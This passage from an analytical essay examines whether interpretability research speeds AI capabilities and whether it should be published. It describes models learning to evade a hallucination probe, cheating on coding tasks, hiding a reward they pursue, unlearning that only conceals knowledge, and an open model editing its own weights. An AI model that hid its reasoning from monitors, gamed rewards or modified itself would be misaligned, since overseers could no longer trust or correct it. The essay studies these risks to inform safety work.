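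Suppose the text has only two tokens. A maths feature has activations of 2 and 1, and its d · g_t values are −0.3 and −0.2, so its score is (−0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.4. A pirate feature has activations of 1 and 3 and d · g_t values of −0.1 and −0.3, so its score is (−0.1 − 0.9) / 2 = −0.5. The pirate feature's score is more negative, so a model trained on this text would learn slightly more piracy than maths.

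Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the data still reward pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath writes that better algorithms exist, and names several published methods that inspired Goodfire's. One is concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the directions for unwanted concepts during training so that the model learns to do without them. Nanda and colleagues use the same method as a worked example of a safety project, so the two organisations' techniques overlap more than their stated missions.

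Goodfire expects this approach to let models learn from fewer examples and to give a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement for the same increase in compute. Both would clearly be capability gains, but they are still predictions. The essay gives no benchmark results and describes current techniques as able to shape only relatively simple behaviours.

McGrath also addresses the fear that interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves until they become superintelligent. He writes that Goodfire isn't trying to do that, and that because others seem to be racing towards superintelligence, it wants to speed up alignment techniques that might keep pace. Goodfire's stated aims don't determine what other developers would do with a training method that gave a better return on compute.

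Work meant to improve a model's capabilities can also make the model easier to interpret, even when no one intends that. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, another Goodfire essay, revisits InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With later architectural changes that other researchers designed to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, though the model's size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata presents the essay's wider theory as a working hypothesis.

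### Rewards from a model's internal features

Goodfire's main measured result so far concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses features, a model's internal representations of concepts such as factuality, to compute the reward in reinforcement learning. Researchers normally use features to monitor or steer a finished model. Using them as rewards helps with tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a long biography, where checking every claim takes much more work than marking a maths answer.

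Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes a way to train a model to hallucinate less, using a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The model in training writes text, a frozen copy of the original model reads it, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations for signs of hallucination. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write text that shows fewer of those signs. Third-party summaries of the paper put the reduction in hallucinations at 58%. The company's own account reports no off-target effects. It also says that the probe still works as a monitor on the trained model, and that extra computation at test time improves the results further. A single figure for the reduction could therefore combine hallucinations the model learned to avoid with those the probe caught afterwards, so the two should be measured separately.

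This intervention came from interpretability research, but whether to call the result safety or capability is partly subjective, because a model that makes fewer false claims is easier both to trust and to sell. The experiment targeted factual accuracy, so it doesn't directly show whether a similar reward would improve maths or code. A natural follow-up would be to try a reward that scores the soundness of each step in a proof.

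### Does training on an internal signal spoil it?

Many safety researchers object to the whole approach. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links it to what some of them call "the most forbidden technique", in which a developer builds a detector for bad thoughts in a model and penalises the model whenever the detector fires. The model then learns to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses, so it still misbehaves but the detector no longer fires.

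As a toy example, suppose a model's activation is (3, 3) when it makes something up and (0, 0) when it doesn't, and a probe reads only the first number. If training penalises the probe's output and can adjust the activations directly, the smallest change that avoids the penalty may be from (3, 3) to (0, 3). Later layers can still use the second number, so the model keeps making things up while the probe reads 0.

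Goodfire accepts that naive versions of the method fail in this way, so it runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained can affect the probe only by changing the text it writes, because the probe doesn't read that model's activations during training. McGrath reports that the reward kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and that, to his surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. If training had taught the model to hide them, the probe should have become worse at detecting them.

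That is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, but it covers only one behaviour and comes from a company with a commercial interest in the answer. The model could also learn to write text that looks truthful to the frozen copy, perhaps by making vaguer claims. More importantly, the frozen copy has access only to the text, so it can't detect a plan that the trained model forms without writing it down. The safeguard therefore helps least with misalignment that the model doesn't put into words, which is what Anthropic's team most wants to monitor. To reward or punish hidden thoughts, a developer would have to read the activations of the model being trained, and the original objection would then apply in full.

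Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed keeping interpretability as a "test set", a check that developers run on a finished model and don't train on. Goodfire's approach seems to conflict with this, and McGrath says the tension is real. One possible solution is to train with some interpretability methods and test with others. Sparse autoencoders use little enough compute to run throughout training, while AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length could do the final check.

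How well this works depends on whether the two sets of tools miss the same bad cases. If each set misses 10% of them, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when the mistakes are the same. Training would also tend to favour whatever the first set misses. McGrath acknowledges that today's most successful tools are built on some of the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. He describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run.

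Other people's replies are more tentative. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that selecting parts of a gradient is structurally different from penalising a detector, but did not know whether the difference matters. Another had no opinion on Goodfire or language models but defended the general idea of linking interpretability to rewards, using human compassion as an example. That argument shows at most that some system could be trained safely on internal signals.

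Some related evidence comes from methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide knowledge of cybersecurity rather than remove it. This shows how easily training can change what a test measures while leaving the underlying problem in place, although these methods didn't involve training against an interpretability probe.

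Goodfire's more recent work uses a probe in a less risky way. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the company studied reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by cheating, for example by copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem itself. Three leading open models cheated in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark. The researchers computed a direction as a difference of means from simple artificial coding examples, and found that probes could catch cheating that a monitor reading the chain of thought had missed.

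They suggest using the probes to decide when to pause a training run, or to find broken tasks that invite cheating and repair them. No gradient flows from the probes to the model, so the model has much less opportunity to learn to fool them. Some pressure to evade the probes remains, because cheating they miss would still be rewarded. But this approach could improve training while keeping the probes useful as monitors, and it seems a more sensible place to start than using the same signal as a reward. Goodfire is still researching whether this approach stops models from learning to cheat.

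### What companies publish and what they keep

The companies' written publication policies barely cover cases like these. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, comes closest. Anthropic wrote there that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI. It classed more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities research, and mechanistic interpretability and influence functions as "alignment science". Using influence functions to pick better problems for reinforcement learning would belong in both categories, and the document has no rule for that.

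OpenAI's 2018 charter is more general and doesn't mention interpretability. In it, the company expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it published, and expected sharing safety research to become more important. The clearest evidence on Google DeepMind is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, largely to protect its competitive position. Such a rule could easily cover a method for improving Gemini's reasoning, even if the method came from interpretability research.

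Some companies publish such results. Researchers at Apple and ByteDance helped produce the circuit-training and data-selection experiments described earlier, and Goodfire expects to release a substantial amount of its work on interpretability tools. These examples can't show how much companies keep private.

If Anthropic still follows its 2023 statement, it would not publish a finding such as a vector that made Claude much better at maths. The lack of published gains on frontier models is therefore poor evidence that nobody has tried these methods there, or that they don't work. It is equally poor evidence of secret success, because a company that steered its best model and gained nothing would have little reason to write a paper about it. The DeepMind team was unusually open about its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

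## Do such results advance capabilities more than safety, and should they be published?

AI companies can decide in private whether to publish a finding that makes their models better at maths. Safety researchers publicly debated the same choice in 2023, when the main examples were H3 and Hyena, two architectures that drew on induction heads. Nearly all of them wanted research to advance safety relative to capabilities. They disagreed about whether interpretability does this and, if it doesn't, whether keeping findings secret would help.

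### Which date comes first

The standard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term in its title to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. In a 2019 version, which *Differential technological development* quotes, Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that raise or lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if, as one objection holds, people will inevitably develop every feasible one. A vaccine, for example, helps far more if it exists before the outbreak. The idea long circulated mainly among people who study such risks. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues set out to examine when anyone could put it into practice.

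For AI, let T_AI be the time until someone builds a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and T_safety the time until researchers know how to make such a system safe. The margin is

M = T_AI − T_safety

Research passes the test if it makes M more likely to be positive. As a rough guide, it should shorten the time needed for safety work by more than it shortens the time until dangerous AI.

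People often use a looser version, in which research is good on balance if it produces, say, two units of safety progress for each unit of capability progress. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) because some safety work has to happen in sequence, with each idea depending on the one before. In his toy model, making AI safe takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that many people can work on at once, and the other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. A finding that completed all 900 divisible person-years but brought dangerous AI two years closer would leave 24 years for work that takes 25.

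Soares considers studying an artificial mind with transparency tools the clearest example of divisible work, and developing a theory of minds and optimisation the clearest example of sequential work. On his view, most interpretability research speeds up a part of the problem that isn't limiting overall progress.

Whether a finding helps safety on balance can depend on what work remains. Suppose a finding cuts the time to dangerous AI by 5% and the time needed for hands-on safety work by 20%, but doesn't speed up theory. Safety needs both hands-on work and theory, which proceed in parallel. If the remaining theory will take longer than the hands-on work, the finding brings dangerous AI closer without making the safety work finish any sooner.

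| Time to dangerous AI | Hands-on safety work left | Theory left | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 6 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 50 | 11 | 6 | +39.0 | +38.7 |

If safety needs 11 more years of hands-on work, the finding moves its completion from year 11 to year 8.8 and the arrival of dangerous AI from year 10 to year 9.5, so safety now comes first. If theory is the bottleneck, the finding doesn't speed up safety but still brings dangerous AI half a year closer, which is enough to put dangerous AI first. If dangerous AI is 50 years away, a 5% speed-up brings it 2.5 years closer, while safety is completed only 2.2 years sooner. The margin shrinks by 0.3 years, which hardly changes the chance of disaster.

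Nobody knows these numbers. Soares's conclusion depends on a long theoretical bottleneck, and a researcher who thinks safety will come mostly from testing and monitoring has no reason to accept that conclusion. One reply to his note also questions whether the arrival date matters most. It puts more weight on the time between understanding roughly how advanced AI will work and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and suggests that keeping working systems close to what is technically possible could lengthen that period. On this view, getting a model to show an ability it already has could even be useful, because the ability would otherwise appear suddenly later.

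### The positions in 2023

In April 2023 the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan asked several colleagues for their opinions and published the answers with their own analysis in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought it was "straightforwardly good" to publish almost all interpretability research. It worried him so little compared with other issues that he suspected its critics were following a moral rule against contributing to AI at all, rather than estimating consequences. He distrusted new moral rules for such complicated decisions, and thought people who cared about such rules should start with bigger issues, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI companies.

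Neel Nanda cared more about which research people choose than about how they publish it. He thought research that would do direct harm once published is mostly not worth doing, so a rule about secrecy comes too late. He wanted a large field that included academics who were excited about better AI, and he considered "do no harm" too high a standard for such a field. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build more capable models without adding to anyone's understanding. But he found it hopeless and paralysing to try to trace every indirect effect, such as somebody later building on a fundamental insight, especially for newcomers, whose first projects rarely have much effect.

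Stephen Casper questioned whether interpretability should be treated as a single category here. He argued that all basic machine learning research can make models more capable, and that different kinds of interpretability probably have very different effects. He noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also has roots in safety research, was already changing the world while people worried about research on circuits. Many methods that made networks easier to interpret also made them perform worse, which he saw as an extra reason to publish them. Like Nanda, he thought that work too risky to publish was often better left undone. A commenter on the post argued that anyone who strongly suspects a result will advance capabilities should withhold it, as physicists once did with results on nuclear fission, but that this rule is not specific to interpretability.

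Lucius Bushnaq thought interpretability had caused little harm because it was still very bad at explaining models and so hadn't improved them much. Detecting deception reliably might, in his view, require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand in the programming language C, without any numerical optimisation. Anyone with that much understanding could probably build far better models too, because today's architectures came mostly from educated guesswork, if that, and are unlikely to be near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. Bushnaq wanted the field to prepare early, with stronger norms of secrecy and confidentiality agreements, including informal ones that rest on honour.

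Soares had made a similar forecast earlier that month in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and that making it private would slow its growth. But he thought that if it ever became good enough to make a strategic difference, it would start to find serious capability improvements before it solved the safety problem, and would have to go private before then. He proposed what he and others call research closure, a network across organisations whose members would share freely with one another and commit not to use what they learned to advance frontier capabilities. He added that keeping explicitly capabilities-focused research private was much more important than keeping interpretability private.

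Bushnaq, Soares and Nanda disagreed less than it seems, since all three expected good interpretability to help with both safety and capabilities. Nanda thought this tradeoff was clearly worth it and that secrecy would damage a young field. Soares and Bushnaq thought the field needed a plan for when the tradeoff got worse. Nobody could settle the disagreement in 2023, because it depended on whether researchers would recognise that change in time and whether a field used to publishing everything could then stop.

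### The demand for one example

In May 2023 Soares posted *Request*, asking people to stop deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He didn't extend the request to safety researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a side effect they regret. A commenter on the post argued that safety and capabilities work can't be separated, because a successful interpretability tool is a debugger, and engineers in other fields, such as computer graphics, work much faster with good debuggers.

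Another commenter, apparently Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, challenged this one to name a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. He argued that something being conceivable doesn't show that it happens, and that the record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". He wanted researchers to measure safety and general ability separately instead of trusting their own sense of the balance.

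The only example anyone offered was Hyena, which might allow much longer texts if it worked as well as its paper claimed. That is a weak answer to a demand for a substantial, state-of-the-art and decisive example. But the demand was also very strict. Most advances in AI have many causes, and a hint that saves a capabilities researcher three months of trial and error would not qualify, even though it would shorten the time to dangerous AI.

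Chan defended the same side a few months later, in the discussion of *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about H3. He wrote that other authors had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but he knew of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and especially none that had survived scaling. Structure that people build into networks by hand usually helps less than more compute and data. Chan didn't conclude that everything was safe to publish, because so few ideas survive that we learn little from each case, and the rare one that does survive could matter a great deal.

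His main opponent in that discussion thought the field did more harm than good. He argued that more people work on capabilities than on safety, and capabilities are easier to improve, so a dual-use insight is more likely to be used for capabilities. Another commenter objected that if capabilities researchers already have many ways to make progress, one more may hardly help them, while a first workable method could greatly help safety researchers who have none.

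The opponent advised studying things with an obvious safety use, above all the values of models. His best example was activation additions, which are steering vectors computed from opposite prompts. Most experiments that steer models towards better reasoning now build on this method. Its narrow safety purpose didn't keep it out of capabilities work, because the arithmetic is the same whether the two sets of prompts differ in kindness or in correct answers.

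### Graded audiences

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed differential publishing, a middle course between publishing everything and closing the field. Researchers choose the audience for each result based on how easily it could advance safety and how easily it could advance capabilities. The most limited option is a private document shared with a few trusted people. Next comes a post on a forum such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about safety, then a public preprint, and finally a major conference. The order isn't strict, since a forum post that spreads on social media can reach more people than a conference paper.

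They expected foundational insights to carry the most risk, because these can change how people design or train every model. Methods for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, seemed safer, and finding another example of a known kind of circuit seemed safer still. They advised anyone unsure to ask a more experienced colleague, and recommended caution by default because nobody can take a publication back.

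They also warned against being reassured by a good record, since a few findings have most of the impact. Suppose one result in a hundred would speed up AI substantially. A field would then have a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of publishing 50 papers without such a result, and the next paper would still have a one in a hundred chance of containing one.

Their criteria give the following grades for some cases from earlier sections:

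| Finding | Where it could be used | Evidence of a gain | Sensible first audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues' reflection vector | Close relatives of one small model | Good, with short answers | Everyone |
| Astra's edit against looping | Models with a similar fault | Good, but simpler fixes exist | Everyone |
| Hua and colleagues' text selection | Almost any pretraining run | Weak | Everyone, unless a larger test shows a big gain |
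| Goodfire's hoped-for better return to scale | Almost any large training run | No published results | A small circle, if it works |

A finding's risk grade should depend much more on how widely it applies and how much it helps at scale than on the kind of interpretability behind it. For example, Hobbhahn and Chan placed probes near the safe end of the range in 2023, but Goodfire later used one to compute rewards for training. Foundational work also isn't always risky, because explaining something every model already learns may leave engineers with nothing to change.

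Restricting the audience does harm, mostly to outsiders. Independent researchers and students need public work to get noticed, funded or hired, and they often don't know the people who exchange private documents. Someone asked James Payor, who favoured more closure, how sharing within a trusted cluster would work outside a single organisation, and he had no better suggestion than keeping results inside one research group. He admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought even that was probably harmful to publish, because it had helped to inspire Hyena. He preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops. Nanda answered that public work of that quality draws many talented people into interpretability, which is a very large benefit if they go on to do useful safety research.

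Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Because the MIT team released complete logs, Maier could sort its eight experiments by strength. Some rest on thousands of trials, others on three or four correct answers to toy problems the team had designed. Within weeks, others had also shown that switching thinking off does about as well as Astra's edit. If the results had been shared only within a closed network, its members might still believe that an AI had multiplied another model's mathematical ability by six, and might be making plans on that basis.

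The pseudonymous commenter 1a3orn gave the best argument for openness in a reply to Soares's April post. 1a3orn argued that if interpretability works like software, it will improve through thousands of small contributions from users, as the machine-learning library PyTorch did, and a closed group can't supply those. People who favour secrecy tend to imagine instead that one great insight will solve it. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead after five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Whether that trade-off is a good one again depends on the margin, since six months can be trivial or decisive.

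Another problem is that a network meant to exclude anyone who might use a finding for capabilities would have to include the companies that train the strongest models, because otherwise its safety methods wouldn't protect anybody. Those companies are also best placed to use the methods to make models more capable. A promise from a company's interpretability team doesn't bind the team that trains its next model, so the network would need rules about what teams in the same company can share with each other, which the 2023 proposals don't include.

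### The forecasts against the record

The central forecast by Soares and Bushnaq is still untested, because nobody yet understands models deeply enough to test it. Nobody can write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer have complete understanding as their main aim. So the fact that deep understanding hasn't produced a large capability gain isn't evidence against the forecast.

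They expected the trouble to come with that understanding, though, and the gains since 2023 have come mostly from shallow methods. Subtracting one average activation from another, for example, requires almost no theory of how a model reasons. The gains were smaller than the forecast implied, and this mild dual use began earlier, well before researchers could reverse-engineer anything important.

Chan's claim that nothing had survived scaling needs some revision, because hybrids of linear and full attention and the extra softmax term in gpt-oss are both in serious use. But the hybrids come mostly from a separate line of work on efficient attention, and the benefit of the extra term is unknown. Hendrycks's challenge therefore still has no convincing public answer after more than three years, although companies may have unpublished ones.

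A commenter on Soares's April post made a forecast that has held up better. Reporting a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and others, the commenter suggested that trial and error would become more expensive as models did, and that developers would look to interpretability for ideas. Apple and ByteDance researchers have since used it to choose components and data, and Goodfire attracted investors while promising to use it to design training. These examples are stronger evidence of demand than of results, but researchers trying to improve models will search much harder for capability gains than the safety researchers of 2023 did.

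Casper expected that interpretability would usually reduce performance, and the evidence for this is mixed. Sparse autoencoders still lose information when they rebuild activations, but changes meant to improve training made InceptionV1's neurons easier to interpret. Nanda had hoped that the field wouldn't come to admire people for making "a number go up", but by 2026 many papers led with a benchmark score. He had also singled out interpretability-assisted reinforcement learning as important to practise and likely to improve both safety and capabilities. Goodfire's training against hallucinations closely fits that description.

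On this record, the published results have probably advanced capabilities very little, and publishing nearly all of them was the right choice. That doesn't mean they passed the differential-progress test of advancing safety more than capabilities. A steering vector that shortens maths answers does almost nothing for safety either, and the ratio of two near-zero effects could be almost anything. The test is most useful for the rare result that has a large effect on capabilities, safety or both.

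### Would someone else have found it?

A finding speeds up AI only until somebody else would have made it. If a method makes AI progress faster by a fraction f, and others would have found it d days later, publishing it now brings dangerous AI closer by about

f · d

If a method makes progress 2% faster and would otherwise have appeared 180 days later, publishing it now brings AI progress forward by 3.6 days, or by more than a month if it would otherwise have appeared five years later. The safety benefit also counts only until someone else would have supplied it.

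Independent discovery does happen in this field. According to the discussion of H3, two groups arrived at closely related steering methods at about the same time, one through activation additions and the other through research on a model that played the board game Othello. Other researchers had also reached the same advice as Kou and colleagues about hard maths problems, without using influence functions. In both cases, withholding one paper would have delayed capabilities researchers very little.

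Soares argues that mainstream work is more likely to affect when advanced AI arrives, but less likely to affect it much, because somebody else will probably have the same idea within months or years. He thinks an unusual idea is less likely to matter at all, but if it does, nobody else may find it for a long time. So an unusual finding that works deserves more caution than a mainstream one, even if both give the same benchmark gain.

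Astra's edit of the small Qwen model is a good test of the argument because Pause AI objected to it immediately. Franzen reports the objection, which came from the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes. Pause AI wants developers to stop building frontier systems until someone proves them safe and they are under democratic control. Its fear that weight editing could speed up dangerous progress is reasonable if AI systems become good at improving other AI systems or themselves. But keeping such results secret wouldn't meet Pause AI's demand, since a company could still edit its models in private.

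As Goedecke argued, the edit needed no unusual insight, and Takehi and colleagues note that Alibaba's documentation for the model warned of the loops. Withholding the fix would barely have delayed others from finding it. It matters more that a general-purpose model could carry out the whole investigation by itself. A day later, in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) repeated one of the simpler demonstrations, asking an open model on a laptop to work out from a tiny network's raw weights what the network does. Later that month, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) described an open model with 27 billion parameters that improved itself by editing its own weights and was also tested on repairing a damaged copy of itself.

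This speed doesn't prove that others would have found the method anyway. Willison was following up the published post, so his result shows how easy the demonstration was to copy, not how soon someone else would have thought of it. Publication may have caused the rush of work that now makes the discovery look inevitable. Projects already under way before 2 November would be better evidence, as would groups that reached the same method without having seen the post.

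If ten groups are close to the same method, each can correctly conclude that holding back would delay it by only a few weeks. All ten then publish or build on it, although together they could have delayed it much longer. A commenter on Soares's *Request* used the few-weeks argument to defend ARC Evals, an organisation that tested whether AI systems were dangerous. Its work may have inspired AutoGPT, an early attempt to make a language model act by itself, but the commenter argued that this probably made no more than a few weeks' difference because so many people were building similar things. The argument is a fair defence of one safety organisation whose work also has large benefits, but it would be a poor defence of an entire industry.

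### When AI systems do the research

In 2023, a finding was put to use only if human researchers read it, believed it and had time to try it. That is changing quickly. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quoted a warning from Anthropic's filings for its public share offering that the company might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found that AI was roughly doubling Anthropic's pace.

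If AI doubles the speed of all research, publishing the method still loses the same share of the time left before dangerous AI. The method would have taken 180 days to reappear and now takes 90, so publishing it loses 1.8 days instead of 3.6. But the time left has also halved, and developers get as much done in those 1.8 days as they used to in 3.6.

Withholding a method is less useful if AI speeds up rediscovery more than it speeds up other work. Many interventions in this field are unusually well suited to automated search because they have only a few settings and a computer can score the results. An AI agent can try thousands of combinations of layer, direction and strength without a theory of which should work. If the only secret is which layer and strength to use, a company with plenty of compute will soon find it.

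Other effects make withholding results more valuable. Most published papers used to have little influence because people were too busy to try them. AI agents can now read a new paper on the day it appears, implement it and test it on a company's own models, so a minor result is much more likely to reach a frontier system than it was in 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan listed future AI systems among the possible readers of interpretability research, though they were thinking mainly of systems that learn how people measure their safety. A detailed account of what a monitor can't detect would also help a model that tried to evade it.

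Automation also affects who loses from secrecy. A leading company could use its strong internal models to rediscover a withheld method soon, while an academic group with a few processors might take years or never manage it. Secrecy could therefore mostly slow the outside researchers who check the companies. Sharing the method with those researchers under an agreement, as Soares proposed, makes more sense than keeping it within a single lab.

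The balance between sequential and divisible safety work may also shift. If AI systems learn to do the slow theoretical part, years of sequential thought could shrink to months, and Soares's main objection to dual-use research would weaken. If they speed up experiments and engineering much more than theory, his objection would become stronger, because capabilities researchers would gain most while slow theoretical work still held back safety research. Researchers who have to decide now whether to publish should pay special attention to methods that let AI systems find further improvements by themselves. A single steering vector helps one model, but an automated procedure that reliably finds good edits for any large model could be reused on each new one. A small circle of trusted testers should see such a procedure first.

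## Do performance gains strengthen the safety argument for interpretability?

A method that raises scores may bring dangerous AI a little closer, but the gain might also be evidence that interpretability works. Whether it is depends on which part of the safety argument is in doubt. The argument holds only if the field's findings are true of the models and people can use them to make AI less dangerous. A higher maths score can be decent evidence that a finding is true without being evidence that it reduces risk.

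### Improvement as a test of an explanation

Potts makes the most direct case that analysis should lead to better models. Against sceptics who define interpretability as analysis only, Potts argues that the best techniques tend to be ones that researchers can also use to improve a model. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image classifiers to find a classifier that set a record on ImageNet, a standard photo-recognition test. Potts also argues that findings can help simple methods scale, in response to sceptics who cite Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that simple methods with more compute eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. For example, researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found limits in the original scheme, and their replacements helped make today's very long context windows possible.

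Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, that using a finding in practice is a stricter test of whether it is true, because a pattern that exists only in the analysis is unlikely to help. The test is most convincing when an account of a mechanism correctly predicts what a particular change will do on tasks that nobody used to build the account.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence:

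odds after the gain = odds before × P(gain if the account is true) / P(gain if it is false)

Suppose someone gives even odds that a vector represents checking one's work. If adding it would raise the score 60% of the time when that interpretation is true and 30% of the time when it is false, a gain moves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. A more specific prediction might be that adding the vector helps where the model makes careless mistakes and has no effect where the model lacks the knowledge, and that subtracting it hurts performance. If that whole pattern would appear 40% of the time when the interpretation is true and 2% of the time when it is false, seeing it moves the odds to 20 to 1, or 95%.

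The formula doesn't require the score to go up, so a predicted drop can also confirm an account. A gain is usually harder to get by accident, though, because random changes tend to lower the score. One of the best confirmations in the reasoning experiments came when Sinii and colleagues added the word "To" to a prompt and got most of a trained vector's gain. Their account of that vector is very probably true, but it explains how a model starts a maths answer, which safety researchers were not worried about.

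In a test that used no benchmark, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the team's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into written descriptions and back, produced text about the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. This result is hard to explain as the vector simply promoting a word from the edited text, so it tests the description better than most maths gains do. The result is fragile, however. Small changes to the prompt altered Claude's behaviour, and the setup doesn't seem to work through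 Anthropic's public interface.

### How an intervention can work under a wrong description

In the earlier toy model, the unembedding weights were (2, 0, 1) for "So" and (0, 1, 2) for "Wait". Adding the steering vector (0, 1, 1) raised the two scores by 1 and 3. Adding (−1, −3, 3) has the same effect, although the two vectors are at right angles. They differ by (1, 4, −2), which changes neither score, so nobody could tell from the model's output which was the "real" direction for second looks.

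Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output score responds to small changes in the activation. If n is a vector for which Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv

and the vectors v and v + n have the same effect, at least for small pushes. The pair then tested five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made little difference to the measured trait. In one case, two standard methods produced vectors 123 degrees apart with similar results. The proof is more convincing than the experiments, because a steering vector with some noise added still contains the steering vector, and two vectors will also look equivalent if neither does much. But it is enough to block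 the step from "this vector improves reasoning" to "this is the model's direction for reasoning".

A real direction can also be mislabeled, as with the supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested. They don't treat steering results as reliable evidence either way, since simple changes of wording can raise the same benchmark scores. Steering did more harm in their own trial than the "minimal changes" described in their summary. Amplifying the top three features one at a time in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model never raised a score, and one of them cut accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%.

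Other interventions work without any description, including the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained and Claude's edit of the small Qwen model. If gains are this easy to get without understanding, a gain is likely even when the account is false, so it is weak evidence that the account is true. A gain that a good prompt would also have produced is weak evidence too, which is why Orgad and colleagues object when interpretability researchers grade "on a curve" by comparing their methods only with one another.

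A failed intervention isn't decisive either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests several reasons why a vector might fail even if the model represents the concept. For example, the right strength may vary between problems, or the direction may be mixed with other features. An account may still be correct even if it predicts no improvement in maths scores or fails to deliver one.

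### Control, repairs and money

The argument that performance gains reduce risk starts with control. A developer who could direct training as precisely as Goodfire hopes to, and improve maths that way, could presumably also discourage deceit. Developers can check progress in maths against known answers, but they have no such answers for a model's goals, so they may have to assume that a steering vector does what its name suggests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator a steering vector computed from honest and dishonest responses, to help it find out what was wrong with various models. The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

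A second benefit might be the ability to repair models without retraining them. Orgad and colleagues point out that retraining a faulty model is expensive and can introduce new faults, whereas a targeted edit could leave everything else unchanged. They admit that this isn't fully practical yet, but Astra's edit of the looping Qwen model is a promising example. It was also an easy case, because anyone reading the output can see whether the loop is gone. If a model had a hidden goal, developers might remove the symptoms they know about and leave the cause. Training on internal signals raises the same worry.

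In August 2025, Potts conceded that interpretability still had no safety success story to point to. OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, without using any circuit or feature. Potts thought that a meaningful role for interpretability in that work would have been convincing.

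Potts nevertheless recommends more "concrete wins" in improving models and less dependence on AI safety as the field's purpose. Companies will pay for tools that improve their products, and safety researchers need some of the same tools. NLAs, for instance, are expensive. The main stage of training one for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and it writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, far too many to monitor an entire training run. Commercial investment could bring such costs down. The prospect of this funding is probably the best of these arguments, but a customer who wants better maths scores has little reason to pay for the slow work of checking whether an NLA's descriptions of activations are true.

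### The rocket analogy

The best-known argument on the other side compares interpretability to the space race. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, the pseudonymous writer plex (2024) was surprised that the United States had spent 4.4% of its federal budget on the space race at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could see their work as a great scientific endeavour, which was more motivating than building the means to kill millions.

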